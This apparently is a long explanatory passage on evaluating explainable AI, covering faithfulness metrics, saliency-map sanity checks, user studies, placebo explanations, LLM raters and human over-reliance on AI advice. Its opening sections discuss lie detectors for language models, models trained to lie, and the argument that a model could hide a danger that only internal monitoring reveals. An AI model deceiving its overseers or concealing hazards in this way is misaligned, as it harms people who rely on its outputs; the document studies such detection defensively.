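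A win would also not show that the detector is ready for use. The organisers' definition of lying does not require intent to mislead, so a model that gives a false answer as part of an exercise can count as lying. Many of the models had extra training to make them lie, and real deception may involve leaving something out, with no false statement to check. Lies may also be much rarer in practice. If a detector is right about 89% of lies and 89% of honest statements, and 100 of 10,000 statements are lies, it catches 89 lies but also flags 1,089 honest statements, so only about one warning in 13 is correct.

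### How private money shapes the agenda

Much of the earlier explainable AI research dealt with models that predict loan defaults, diagnoses or machine faults. Little research of this kind would qualify under the foundations' calls for proposals. Schmidt Sciences excludes work on improving human-AI collaboration through transparent reasoning, on AI for science and on general auditing, unless it also assesses deception in language models. Under this rule, a study of whether SHAP helps doctors use a risk score would not qualify.

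Open Philanthropy's call also concentrated on language models. The funder set a high bar for proposals to design more transparent ones, and advised applicants who had a choice of topics to avoid that one. Rudin and colleagues, who argue for models that are interpretable by design, would presumably have prioritized it. None of the seven transparency areas in the call's outline mentions testing explanations on people.

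These calls show what funders reward, but not how many researchers changed subject to get the money. Some would have moved to language models anyway, because the most capable systems are language models. Private grants may also add to the field without taking anyone away from research on credit scoring.

There is a good case for the funders' choice. FAR.AI's Deception Team argues that black-box monitoring needs a trusted model capable enough to supervise the suspect model, and cannot detect knowledge the suspect model never expresses. If a model designs a drug that no human expert can assess, its internal activity may be the only warning that it has hidden a danger. The contest's small white-box advantage is only weak evidence against this, because a judge can check trivia but could not check such a drug. FAR.AI does have an interest in the answer, since *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in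 Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among its main supporters. But its argument does not depend on its funding, and foundations are free to specialise as long as someone else funds the rest.

Some funders pay for explanations of ordinary prediction models. The EU paid for explanations of factory forecasts, and UKRI's call is open to applications in health care and finance. User studies are harder to fund. UKRI excludes projects that are mostly social science, AI Forge's interpretability challenges concentrate on technical methods, and Goodfire's customers want better models. Schmidt Sciences is the most promising private source of funding for user studies, though only on deception. It would fund a dashboard that shows people how truthful a model is being, and it asks when such tools improve the work of human-AI teams. These studies would be worth having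 because a person who learns that 12 out of 13 warnings are false may start to ignore the true one as well.

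## How is an explanation checked against the model it explains?

Researchers usually check an explanation by changing the input or the model and comparing the result with what the explanation implies. For example, if an explanation lists the features that produced an output, removing them should change that output. Such checks have shown that some popular methods reveal little about the model. But a bad explanation can pass any one of these checks, and an explanation's score often depends on technical choices that differ between papers.

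### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which Stefanowski describes as follows:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations on experts doing real tasks, such as radiologists reading scans.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people simpler tasks, such as predicting what a model will output.
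- *Functionally grounded* evaluation uses a computed score and no people.

Computed scores dominate the research literature, partly because they are easy to produce. A program can score explanations of a thousand images without anyone's help, while a study with radiologists needs a hospital's cooperation. Relying on these scores assumes that explanations with higher scores help people more. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that only user studies can test that assumption.

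*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tried to combine the speed of a computed score with the breadth of human judgement by having a language model rate explanations from the point of view of, for example, a manager or a data scientist. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. One of the eight qualities it rated was faithfulness, but it was given only the explanation, the prediction and some facts about the case. It never ran the model being explained on a changed input, so a high rating shows only that an explanation looks faithful.

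### Deletion and insertion tests

Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "seagull". An explanation divides the photograph into three regions and ranks the bird's head first, its body second and the sea third. A *deletion test* blacks out the regions in that order and records the score after each step. Repeating the test with the regions in a random order provides a comparison.

| Order of removal | Start | One region gone | Two gone | All gone | Area under curve |
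|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation's order: head, body, sea | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Random order: sea, body, head | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.68 |

Averaging the scores at the two ends of each step, then averaging the results, gives the area. For the explanation's order this is (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.40, and for the random order it is (0.875 + 0.775 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.68. A smaller area is better, because the score falls early when an explanation puts the regions that matter first. This random order happens to be the exact reverse of the explanation's, which makes the explanation look especially good. A fairer test would average the areas for many random orders.

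An *insertion test* starts with a blank picture and restores the regions in the order the explanation ranks them. In the table, the network gives 0.70 with only the head visible and 0.85 with the head and body. The curve rises from 0.10 to 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90, and the area under it is about 0.68. A larger area is better in this test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gives 0.28 here.

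Both tests use only the order of the regions. They give the same result whether the explanation credits the head with 0.50 and the body with 0.49, or with 0.50 and 0.01. *Infidelity*, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, tests the numbers themselves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write it as

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

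where $s$ is the model's score, $x$ the input, $I$ a random change to the input and $\phi$ the list of attributions. The term $\phi^\top I$ is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. Lower is better.

The invented loan model from the introduction to Shapley values shows a limit of infidelity. Income got a credit of 0.20 and missed payments got 0.30, so removing either feature alone should lower the output by that amount. Removing income actually lowers it by 0.30, and removing missed payments lowers it by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20. The credits correctly predict only the fall of 0.50 from removing both. No pair of numbers could predict all three falls, because 0.30 and 0.40 add up to 0.70, not 0.50. Infidelity penalises the explanation for describing an interaction as a sum, which every method that adds up one number per feature has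 to do.

Other measures calculate the correlation between the attributions and the changes in score. One of them, the *faithfulness estimate*, ranges from −1 to 1 (*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, 2026). Unlike infidelity, a correlation would stay the same if every attribution were ten times too large.

### Removal creates unnatural inputs

As with Shapley values, software has to put something in place of whatever it removes. The seagull network was probably never trained on a picture of a bird with a black square over its head, so part of the fall from 0.90 to 0.50 may come from the square itself rather than the missing head. Suppose that blurring the regions instead gives scores of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.10. The area then rises from 0.40 to 0.58, although neither the network nor the explanation has changed.

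Strange inputs can also make a bad explanation look good. If a black square anywhere in the picture disrupts the network, the score will fall early even when the explanation wrongly ranks the sea as most important.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) warns that studies use different replacement values and other settings, so nobody can reliably compare methods using scores from different papers. A simple precaution is to run the test with more than one kind of replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, and see how much the scores change.

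In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) looked for the least disruptive replacement to use with models that read documents such as receipts and forms. For each candidate, they replaced random parts of the test documents, from 10% to 80%, and measured how much worse the model did, then chose the candidate that did the least damage. They reasoned that all the replacements remove information, so any extra damage probably comes from strangeness. But a replacement might also do less damage because it removes less information. A lightly blurred face, for instance, is still easy to recognise.

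Their results also show how a test can favour a method that resembles it. Of the 13 explanation methods they compared, *occlusion* scored as the most faithful overall. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how much the output changes, much as a deletion test does. Saifullah and colleagues also used the same replacement values to produce the explanations and to score them. Occlusion may be a good method, but its high score partly reflects these similarities.

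### Retraining after removal

Researchers can reduce the problem of unnatural inputs by training a new model on them. They remove the top-ranked features from every training and test example, train the new model on the altered training examples and measure its accuracy on the altered test examples. Black squares in the test images are then no longer unfamiliar, because the training images contain them too. If accuracy drops sharply, the missing features carried information that the rest of the input could not replace.

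But this tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a model predicts ice-cream sales from the temperature in Celsius and ignores a second column with the same temperature in Fahrenheit. A faithful explanation names the Celsius column. When researchers remove that column and retrain, the new model uses Fahrenheit and is just as accurate, so the explanation wrongly appears to have picked an unimportant feature. Shanklin and colleagues leave retraining out of their comparison of measures because it changes the model.

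The shape of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. If an explanation cuts out the exact outline of a bird, a new network might learn to recognise bird-shaped holes. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Testing 13 methods at five levels of removal would mean training 65 models, and more if the runs are repeated to check that the results are not due to chance.

### Stability under small changes

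*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Researchers typically add a little noise to an input many times, recompute the explanation each time and report the average or largest change. An applicant would have reason to doubt an explanation if £1 of extra income reversed the order of the reasons while the model's output stayed the same.

Some methods can give different explanations even for the same input. LIME deletes words at random, so its explanations of the same document can differ between runs unless the software fixes the random seed. Stefanowski lists identical explanations for identical cases as a separate requirement.

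However, stability does not measure whether an explanation is right. A program that told every applicant "your income is too low" would be perfectly stable. A faithful explanation sometimes has to change abruptly because the model's behaviour does. If a lender's model refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000, income is the reason for refusing an applicant who earns £29,999, but if the model also refuses someone who earns £30,001, the reason has to be something else. Attention rollout, which traces how strongly a network's layers connect the parts of an input, was the most stable method in the comparison by Saifullah and colleagues but was not among the four most faithful.

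### Tasks with a known answer

For most real models, nobody knows what the correct explanation is. Researchers can get around this by building a task where they know which parts of the input matter. They might add a bump to 20 points of a flat signal and train a network to recognise the bump's shape. If an explanation highlights 20 points and 14 of them lie in the bump, 70% of the highlighted points are correct. Another common measure divides the 14 shared points by the 26 points that are in the bump, the highlighted area or both, which gives 54%.

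These scores are meaningful only if the network uses the bump. Baer and colleagues caution that accuracy does not guarantee this, though researchers often assume it does. Suppose the program that draws the bumps also leaves a faint mark at the end of every signal, and the network has learned to use the mark instead. An explanation that wrongly highlights the bump would then get a perfect score, and a faithful one that highlights the mark would get zero.

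An explanation method can find a planted feature without using the network. If the feature is a square on a blank background, a program that traces edges will find it every time. To rule this out, researchers have to change the model and see whether the explanation changes too.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used two tests to check saliency maps against the networks they explain. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared each new saliency map with the original. For Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, this took 17 steps and erased everything the network had learned.

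In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. The network could do this only by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A map that explains how a network recognises a handwritten zero should look very different for a network that has only memorised random labels. They ran this test on smaller networks, using handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

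The results differed sharply between methods:

- Plain gradient maps changed substantially and passed. So did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark broad regions of the picture.
- Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, failed too.
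- Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird was still visible in the map after several rounds of randomisation, but the pixels that counted for and against the label had changed. The rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately when the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, but stayed well above zero when they ignored them.

Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the input image is visible in the map. Guided Backprop fails more seriously. Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that uses no neural network. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in the map may conclude that the network used the bird, but an edge detector would have drawn the same outline. A developer looking for a fault could get almost the same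 map from a working network and a useless one.

Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would produce different noise.

Later work supports one part of the result and disputes another. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, in its tests on images, all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to random weights. The corrected version of the paper that Adebayo and colleagues issued in November 2020 still reports that Guided Backprop fails.

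Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could have caused this failure. Each handwritten digit appears alone in its picture, and many of the photographs show a single object in the centre. A correct map of the trained network would highlight the digit or object, but a map of a random network might too, because even untrained layers respond to shapes. The maps would then look alike even if the method worked correctly.

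To test this, they built tasks with known answers. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. The trained network's Guided Backprop map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both photographs. In another task, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and its map again differed clearly from the random network's.

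These experiments show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, so the 2018 tests do not justify rejecting it for every task. But the experiments were small, Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps largely by eye, and the network for the paired photographs was only about 77% accurate. For ordinary photographs, a developer still cannot tell from a Guided Backprop map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they conclude that the sanity checks may be too easy to pass to show which of two methods is better.

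### Do the measures agree?

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), earlier research by Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular computed measures of faithfulness correlated only weakly with one another, and that the explanation method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another.

Saifullah and colleagues got more encouraging results. They compared how 17 measures ranked 13 explanation methods, using four models and eight sets of documents. Five measures of faithfulness, including a version of the deletion test and a correlation measure, agreed strongly with one another. A sixth correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

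Two measures, infidelity and *monotonicity*, agreed with none of the others. Infidelity gave nearly all the methods almost the same score. Monotonicity gives an explanation 1 if the model's score changes steadily in one direction as features are removed, and 0 otherwise. A little noise is enough to break this pattern, so almost every explanation got 0. Saifullah and colleagues consider both measures unsuitable for their setting, though not necessarily for others.

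Agreement among the other five is reassuring but does not prove they are right. They all remove features and use the same replacement values, so an unnatural replacement could distort all their results in the same way.

Two measures can also disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a spam filter scores a message at 0.90. The message contains a link and the words "prize" and "winner", and the filter treats the two words as interchangeable.

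| Feature named by the explanation | Score with only that feature left | Score with only that feature removed |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| The link | 0.30 | 0.50 |

*Sufficiency* measures how much the score falls when only the named feature is kept. "Prize" does better than the link on this measure, because the score falls by 0.40 with only "prize" and by 0.60 with only the link. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the score falls when the named feature is removed. The link does better on this one, because removing "prize" lowers the score by only 0.02 while "winner" is still there. Shanklin and colleagues prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by another. They argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be tested only after someone decides what it is meant to show, for example that a feature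 was enough to produce the output or that the output depended on it.

They apply this argument to credit, where a US lender that refuses a loan must state its "principal reasons", and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports those that contributed most. As with any baseline, the result depends on the reference. Official guidance allows lenders to compare an applicant with people who only just qualified, or with all applicants. If an applicant's savings are average for the first group but far below what is typical for the second, savings could be listed as a main reason under the second comparison but not the first, and both lists could accurately describe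 the model.

Having many measures to choose from tempts researchers to pick the ones that make their methods look best. Quantus, a popular software toolkit, offers over 30, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which argues that faithfulness should not be the only criterion. Likewise, Stefanowski writes that developers of counterfactual methods often design a method to do well on certain criteria and then report that it beats older methods on them. Such comparisons would be more convincing if researchers chose the measures before seeing the results.

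He also suggests a way to handle conflicting criteria. His team generates counterfactuals with several methods, discards any that another beats across the criteria, and picks the remaining one closest to an ideal score on every criterion. The user gets one reasonable answer, but she doesn't learn whether she would have preferred a smaller change or a more realistic one.

### When the data change

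All of these tests assess an explanation of a fixed model. But the relationship between inputs and outcomes often changes, which researchers call *concept drift*, and developers update their models in response. Suppose a bank tells an applicant in January that she would have got a loan with an income of £45,000. By June she earns £45,500, but the bank has retrained its model and now requires at least £48,000 from anyone in her position. The bank refuses her again, even though its explanation was faithful to the January model.

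*Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) examines ways to repair such advice. It concentrates on gradual drift, because a series of small updates may be enough to keep a counterfactual valid when the model changes smoothly. After a sudden change, the old advice could be a poor starting point for repairs. Even successful repairs change what the applicant is told to do, so the bank would have to tell her about each change or promise to honour its original advice for a set period.

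Researchers can also use changes in explanations to find out what has changed in the data. Stefanowski's team did this with *prototypes*, typical examples that summarise how a model treats similar cases. They measured how far the prototypes moved between two periods and how many cases switched from one prototype to another. In experiments, these measures helped detect drift in artificial and real data.

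In other work, his team calculated a shared counterfactual for each group of similar cases, then compared its direction before and after a change. Suppose a group of applicants first needed to raise their income by three units, and after an update needed to raise it by three and cut their debts by four. The *cosine similarity* between the two changes, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, is

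$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 0 \times 4}{\sqrt{3^2 + 0^2}\,\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2}} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.6$$

The drop from 1 to 0.6 shows that the group now needs a different kind of change. But cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of the change. If the required rise in income had doubled from three units to six, the similarity would still be 1, although the loan would be much harder to get.

Drift also makes stability harder to interpret. An explanation that stays the same after a model update may be reliable or out of date, and one that changes may reflect the new model or the randomness of the explanation method. Stefanowski says existing measures mostly describe single moments, and wants researchers to track changes in the data, the model and the explanations together. A bank could first run its explanation method several times on the old model. If the attribution for income varies by 0.02 between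 those runs and shifts by 0.20 after the update, randomness is unlikely to have caused the shift.

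## How are explanations tested on people?

Researchers test an explanation by giving people a task that depends on understanding the model, then comparing those who saw the explanation with those who saw something else. Most papers that introduce an explanation method report no such test. Recent experiments suggest that people's opinions of an explanation poorly predict how much they learned from it.

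### How rare are these tests?

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in five included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked sensible.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower share in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and counted only 128 (0.7%) that had tested explanations on people.

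The shares differ mainly because the two teams counted different kinds of papers. Every paper in the 2022 review introduced a method, so it had something to test. Suh and colleagues included any paper with a term such as "explainable AI" in its title or abstract, so their count could include a study that only uses SHAP to analyse air pollution.

Suh and colleagues also looked less closely for tests than Nauta and colleagues, who read the main text of each paper. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and in effect counted the other 18,001 as untested. Their search terms did not cover "user study", so they could have missed a paper that used that phrase to describe its experiment. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, and the paper's title is an overstatement. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold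 error would raise the share only to 7%. Reading a random sample of the other 18,001 papers would show how large the error is.

Smaller reviews give different figures. Stefanowski cites a review of 381 papers, of which only 5% focused on a deeper evaluation of explanation methods, a stricter requirement than including a user study. Suh and colleagues cite another, in which 8 of 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error included user tests. One in five is the best of these estimates for new methods at leading conferences, although it only covers papers up to 2020.

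Even fewer papers included a good test. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many, participants did little more than say whether they found the method explainable, or they compared it with an alternative that was obviously worse, for instance because it contained grammatical errors.

Not every paper needs a user study. If researchers use an explanation method to discover a scientific principle, other experts can check the principle directly. Nauta and colleagues also collect arguments against testing on users too early or relying on user studies alone. Testing a half-finished method can lead researchers to abandon a good idea, and people tend to favour simple explanations that match what they expected, even when a less expected one is more faithful to the model. These are good reasons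 to run computed tests first, but they do not justify an untested claim that a method helps people.

### What participants do

In *forward simulation*, participants use explanations to predict a model's output. Researchers hide the real output and count how often the predictions match it. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong.

People can do well at this without understanding the model. If a network names 90% of birds correctly, a birdwatcher who ignores the explanations and names each bird will predict at least 90% of its outputs. Researchers can avoid this by including many of the network's mistakes or by using data that nobody has intuitions about. Some explanations also reveal the output that participants are meant to predict. For example, "You would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000" implies that the model refused the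 loan.

In a harder test, participants predict the effect of changing an input. They see an applicant, the model's decision and an explanation, then say what the model would do if the applicant earned £5,000 more. This is closer to what applicants and developers need, because both want to know what to change. The test can also expose explanations that people misread. In the invented loan model, income has a Shapley credit of 0.20, but removing it lowers the output by 0.30. A participant who read the credit as the effect of removing income would wrongly predict a drop of 0.20.

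The easiest approach is to ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system. Their answers matter because people may not use a tool they dislike, but they may prefer an explanation because it matches what they already believe. Stefanowski describes a survey by his student Zofia Frackowiak, in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network had recognised animals in photographs. They clearly preferred one of the three methods, which scored 1,045 points against 763 and 643. They had also said which body parts matter for recognising each animal, and for some animals their preferred explanations correlated strongly with those answers. If a network recognised elephants by the grass behind them, a faithful explanation would highlight the grass, but people would probably prefer one that highlighted the trunk.

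### From question to result

In a user study, Baer and colleagues tested whether people understand a model better when its explanations are more faithful. Earlier researchers had compared several explanation methods and found no clear link between the methods' computed scores and people's predictions. But those methods differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness.

Baer and colleagues invented both the AI and its explanations so that nothing else would vary. Participants saw a wiggly line and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. Lines in class A had an added peak and lines in class B an added valley, always 30 points wide on a line of 200 points. The rest of the line had natural peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a coloured band to show them which part the AI had used. The band did not reveal the class, so participants still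 had to notice whether it marked a peak or a valley.

The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants needed no special expertise because the task was new to everyone. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, which differed only in how much of the coloured band covered the true region. Each person practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each prediction, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

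| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Correct predictions | Named the AI's rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, by 14.6 percentage points. Reducing the overlap further to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out an extra drop of ten points or more. So improving a method's score from 55% to 70% may not help the people who use it.

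The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse explanations mostly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

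Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could name the rule afterwards. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the coloured band without understanding the AI, or they may have struggled to put a shape into words.

People's ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. In the group with 55% overlap, where predictions were barely better than guessing, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct explanations. In the fully correct group, people who gave higher ratings also tended to predict somewhat better, but this link mostly disappeared in the other groups.

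Baer and colleagues published their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before they collected any data, so they could not choose the most flattering result afterwards. Because failing to find an effect does not prove that there is none, they also planned a separate test of whether they could rule out a drop of ten points, or two extra mistakes in 20. When they compared 100% with 85% overlap, they could neither detect a drop nor rule out one that large. The estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

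A larger study might have settled it. A standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ measure how much scores vary within each group (their standard deviations) and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The researchers expected a standard deviation of 17.3 points, so groups of 50 were enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. But scores varied more than they expected, with standard deviations of 23.7 and 17.9 points in the two groups. To have the same chance of detecting a drop of 6.6 points, they would have needed about 125 people per group.

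The experiment used no real AI or explanation method, and it measured correctness as overlap with a known region, which may not correspond to a score on a deletion test. It also had no group without explanations, so the results don't show whether people learned nothing from badly placed bands or were distracted by them from the right part of the line.

### Empty explanations

Comparing people who receive explanations with people who receive none can show whether explanations help, but not why. Any text from an AI system might make people slow down, concentrate or feel that the system is competent. To separate these effects from those of the explanation's content, researchers can give another group *placebo explanations*, which look like explanations but contain no useful information.

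*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used both kinds of comparison group. Its 189 participants, also from Prolific, chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings larger monthly payments but for fewer years, and the rules for married couples are more complicated. A public online calculator supplied the best answers.

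Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages to file for benefits after each one. One group of 63 people saw only those ages. A second group also got a placebo explanation, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third group got a useful reason for the same answer, which was that the person would live a long time and so should wait for larger payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

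| Group | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebo explanation | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Useful explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

Useful explanations cut the average error by 0.53 years compared with placebos, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0025). Compared with no explanation, they cut it by 0.35 years, which fell short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.073). People given useful explanations earned larger bonuses than either other group. The bonus shrank by a quarter for each year of error, reaching zero at four years. The abstract's claim that useful explanations significantly outperformed the other groups on objective measures is true of the bonuses but not of the average errors.

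These numbers show why a study needs both groups. With only the placebo group, Shymanski and colleagues would have reported a benefit one and a half times as large as the benefit over no explanation. If they had used only the group that got no explanation, they could not have told whether people had learned from the reasons or had just paid more attention because there was something to read.

Participants were about equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty, with a difference of at most half a point on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction was also almost unrelated to how well they did in the test. Asking whether the explanations had helped was slightly more informative, because people who said yes tended to make smaller errors. However, the researchers could not establish whether participants rated the useful explanations as more helpful than the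 empty ones.

Other placebo experiments have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues cite one by Eiband and colleagues in which people trusted a system that recommended healthy choices as much when it gave placebo explanations as when it gave real ones. In another, by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw meaningful heatmaps of pictures differed significantly in confidence from those who saw meaningless ones. It may be easier to notice that a heatmap has missed the object in a picture than to notice that a fluent sentence has no content.

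The pension experiment is better evidence about how to test explanations than about the explanation methods researchers use. Shymanski and colleagues wrote the explanations themselves, and the answers they explained were always right. Participants were learning about pensions, as they might from a teacher, rather than about how an opaque model works. The experiment did not test whether LIME or SHAP would beat a placebo.

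### Can a language model replace the participants?

In XAI-Arena, Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, transparency and how much it would help someone take the right next step. To check the scores, they had 48 people rate explanations of one prediction, whether a telephone customer would leave. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, but this was calculated from only four explanations.

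The researchers averaged people's ratings and the language model's ratings of each explanation on each quality, then calculated the correlation across all 32 pairs of averages. This correlation could be high even if the model could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. For example, it would be high if both people and the model gave every explanation about 6 for clarity and about 3 for transparency.

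To choose between explanations, a developer needs the model to rank them as people would on the same quality. The correlation was a perfect 1 for simplicity and for transparency, 0.39 for clarity and −0.89 for help with the next step, where the model tended to rate highest the explanations that people rated lowest. None of these figures is reliable, because each is based on only four explanations, and a random ranking of four would match people's perfectly one time in 24.

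The results also depend on which language model does the rating. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues repeated almost 10,000 ratings with two other models. The correlation between scores for overall interpretability was 0.67 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, but about zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4. GPT-5.4's scores also varied with the role it was told to play. The researchers averaged the scores across roles before comparing them with people's ratings, so they did not check whether real managers would agree with GPT-5.4 playing a manager.

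Even a larger check with perfect agreement would show only that the model can predict people's opinions. The pension participants were as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones, so a language model that predicted their satisfaction perfectly would have given both the same score. To show that such ratings are related to understanding, researchers would have to test whether the explanations a model rates highly also help people predict what the explained system will do. XAI-Arena's participants rated explanations but did no task with them.

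Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using language models to screen large numbers of explanations and select which ones to test on people, rather than replacing people altogether. This is reasonable for finding confusing wording or a badly labelled chart. Discarding a method because a language model rated it poorly would be risky, at least until somebody has checked what the model tends to miss.

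### What would a convincing study look like?

Suppose a bank wants to know whether SHAP helps its complaints staff. When an applicant finds an error in her credit record, the staff have to tell her whether correcting it is likely to change the bank's decision.

The participants should be complaints staff, not students or online workers. They would look at 20 refused applications, each with a proposed correction, and predict whether the bank's real model would change its decision. The decision should change in half the cases, so that always answering "yes" scores only 50%.

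The bank would randomly assign staff to three groups, all of which would see the application and the original decision. One group would get nothing else, another would get a placebo (a list of the applicant's details with a statement that the model considered them), and the third would get the SHAP values. A small pilot should come first. In Frackowiak's pilot, people were confused when explanations from different methods were drawn in different styles, so she redrew them all in the same style.

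Before the study starts, the bank should publish its main measure, which is the share of correct predictions, and the smallest improvement that would justify using SHAP. If that improvement is ten percentage points and scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives about 50 people per group, or 150 in total. Few banks could spare that many complaints staff. The study would need fewer people if each person tried all three versions on different cases, because each person's scores would be compared with their own. But what people learn from the SHAP values may help them on later cases without them, so the order of the versions should vary from person to person.

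A fair comparison should also include the best alternative to SHAP, which is to rerun the model. The bank owns the model, so its staff could enter the corrected record and answer the applicant's question exactly. SHAP would be worth adding only if it helped staff with something that rerunning the model could not.

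## Do explanations help people decide better with AI?

Explanations usually do little to improve people's decisions once people can see the AI's recommendation. In several experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it was right. Explanations help more when they give people a quick way to check the answer.

Forward simulation, which tests whether people can predict a model's output, cannot settle whether explanations help them decide better, because predicting an output is different from knowing when to overrule it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which such tests were misleading about how well people and AI would perform together.

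### One hundred X-rays

Suppose a radiologist has to decide whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. An AI system gets 80 right. She gets 75 right on her own, including 12 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong.

| | Correct where the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct where the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Radiologist alone | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Perfect choice between them | 80 | 12 | 92 |
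| Radiologist with the AI's advice | 72 | 4 | 76 |

If she always knew whose answer to use, she would get 92 right. In practice she accepts 72 of the AI's 80 right answers and corrects 4 of its 20 errors, so she gets 76 right, 4 fewer than the AI alone.

*Appropriate reliance* would mean accepting all 80 of the AI's right answers and rejecting all 20 wrong ones. The radiologist instead accepts 16 wrong answers, which is *over-reliance*, and rejects eight right ones, which is *under-reliance*. Without the AI, she would have got at least eight of those 16 cases right.

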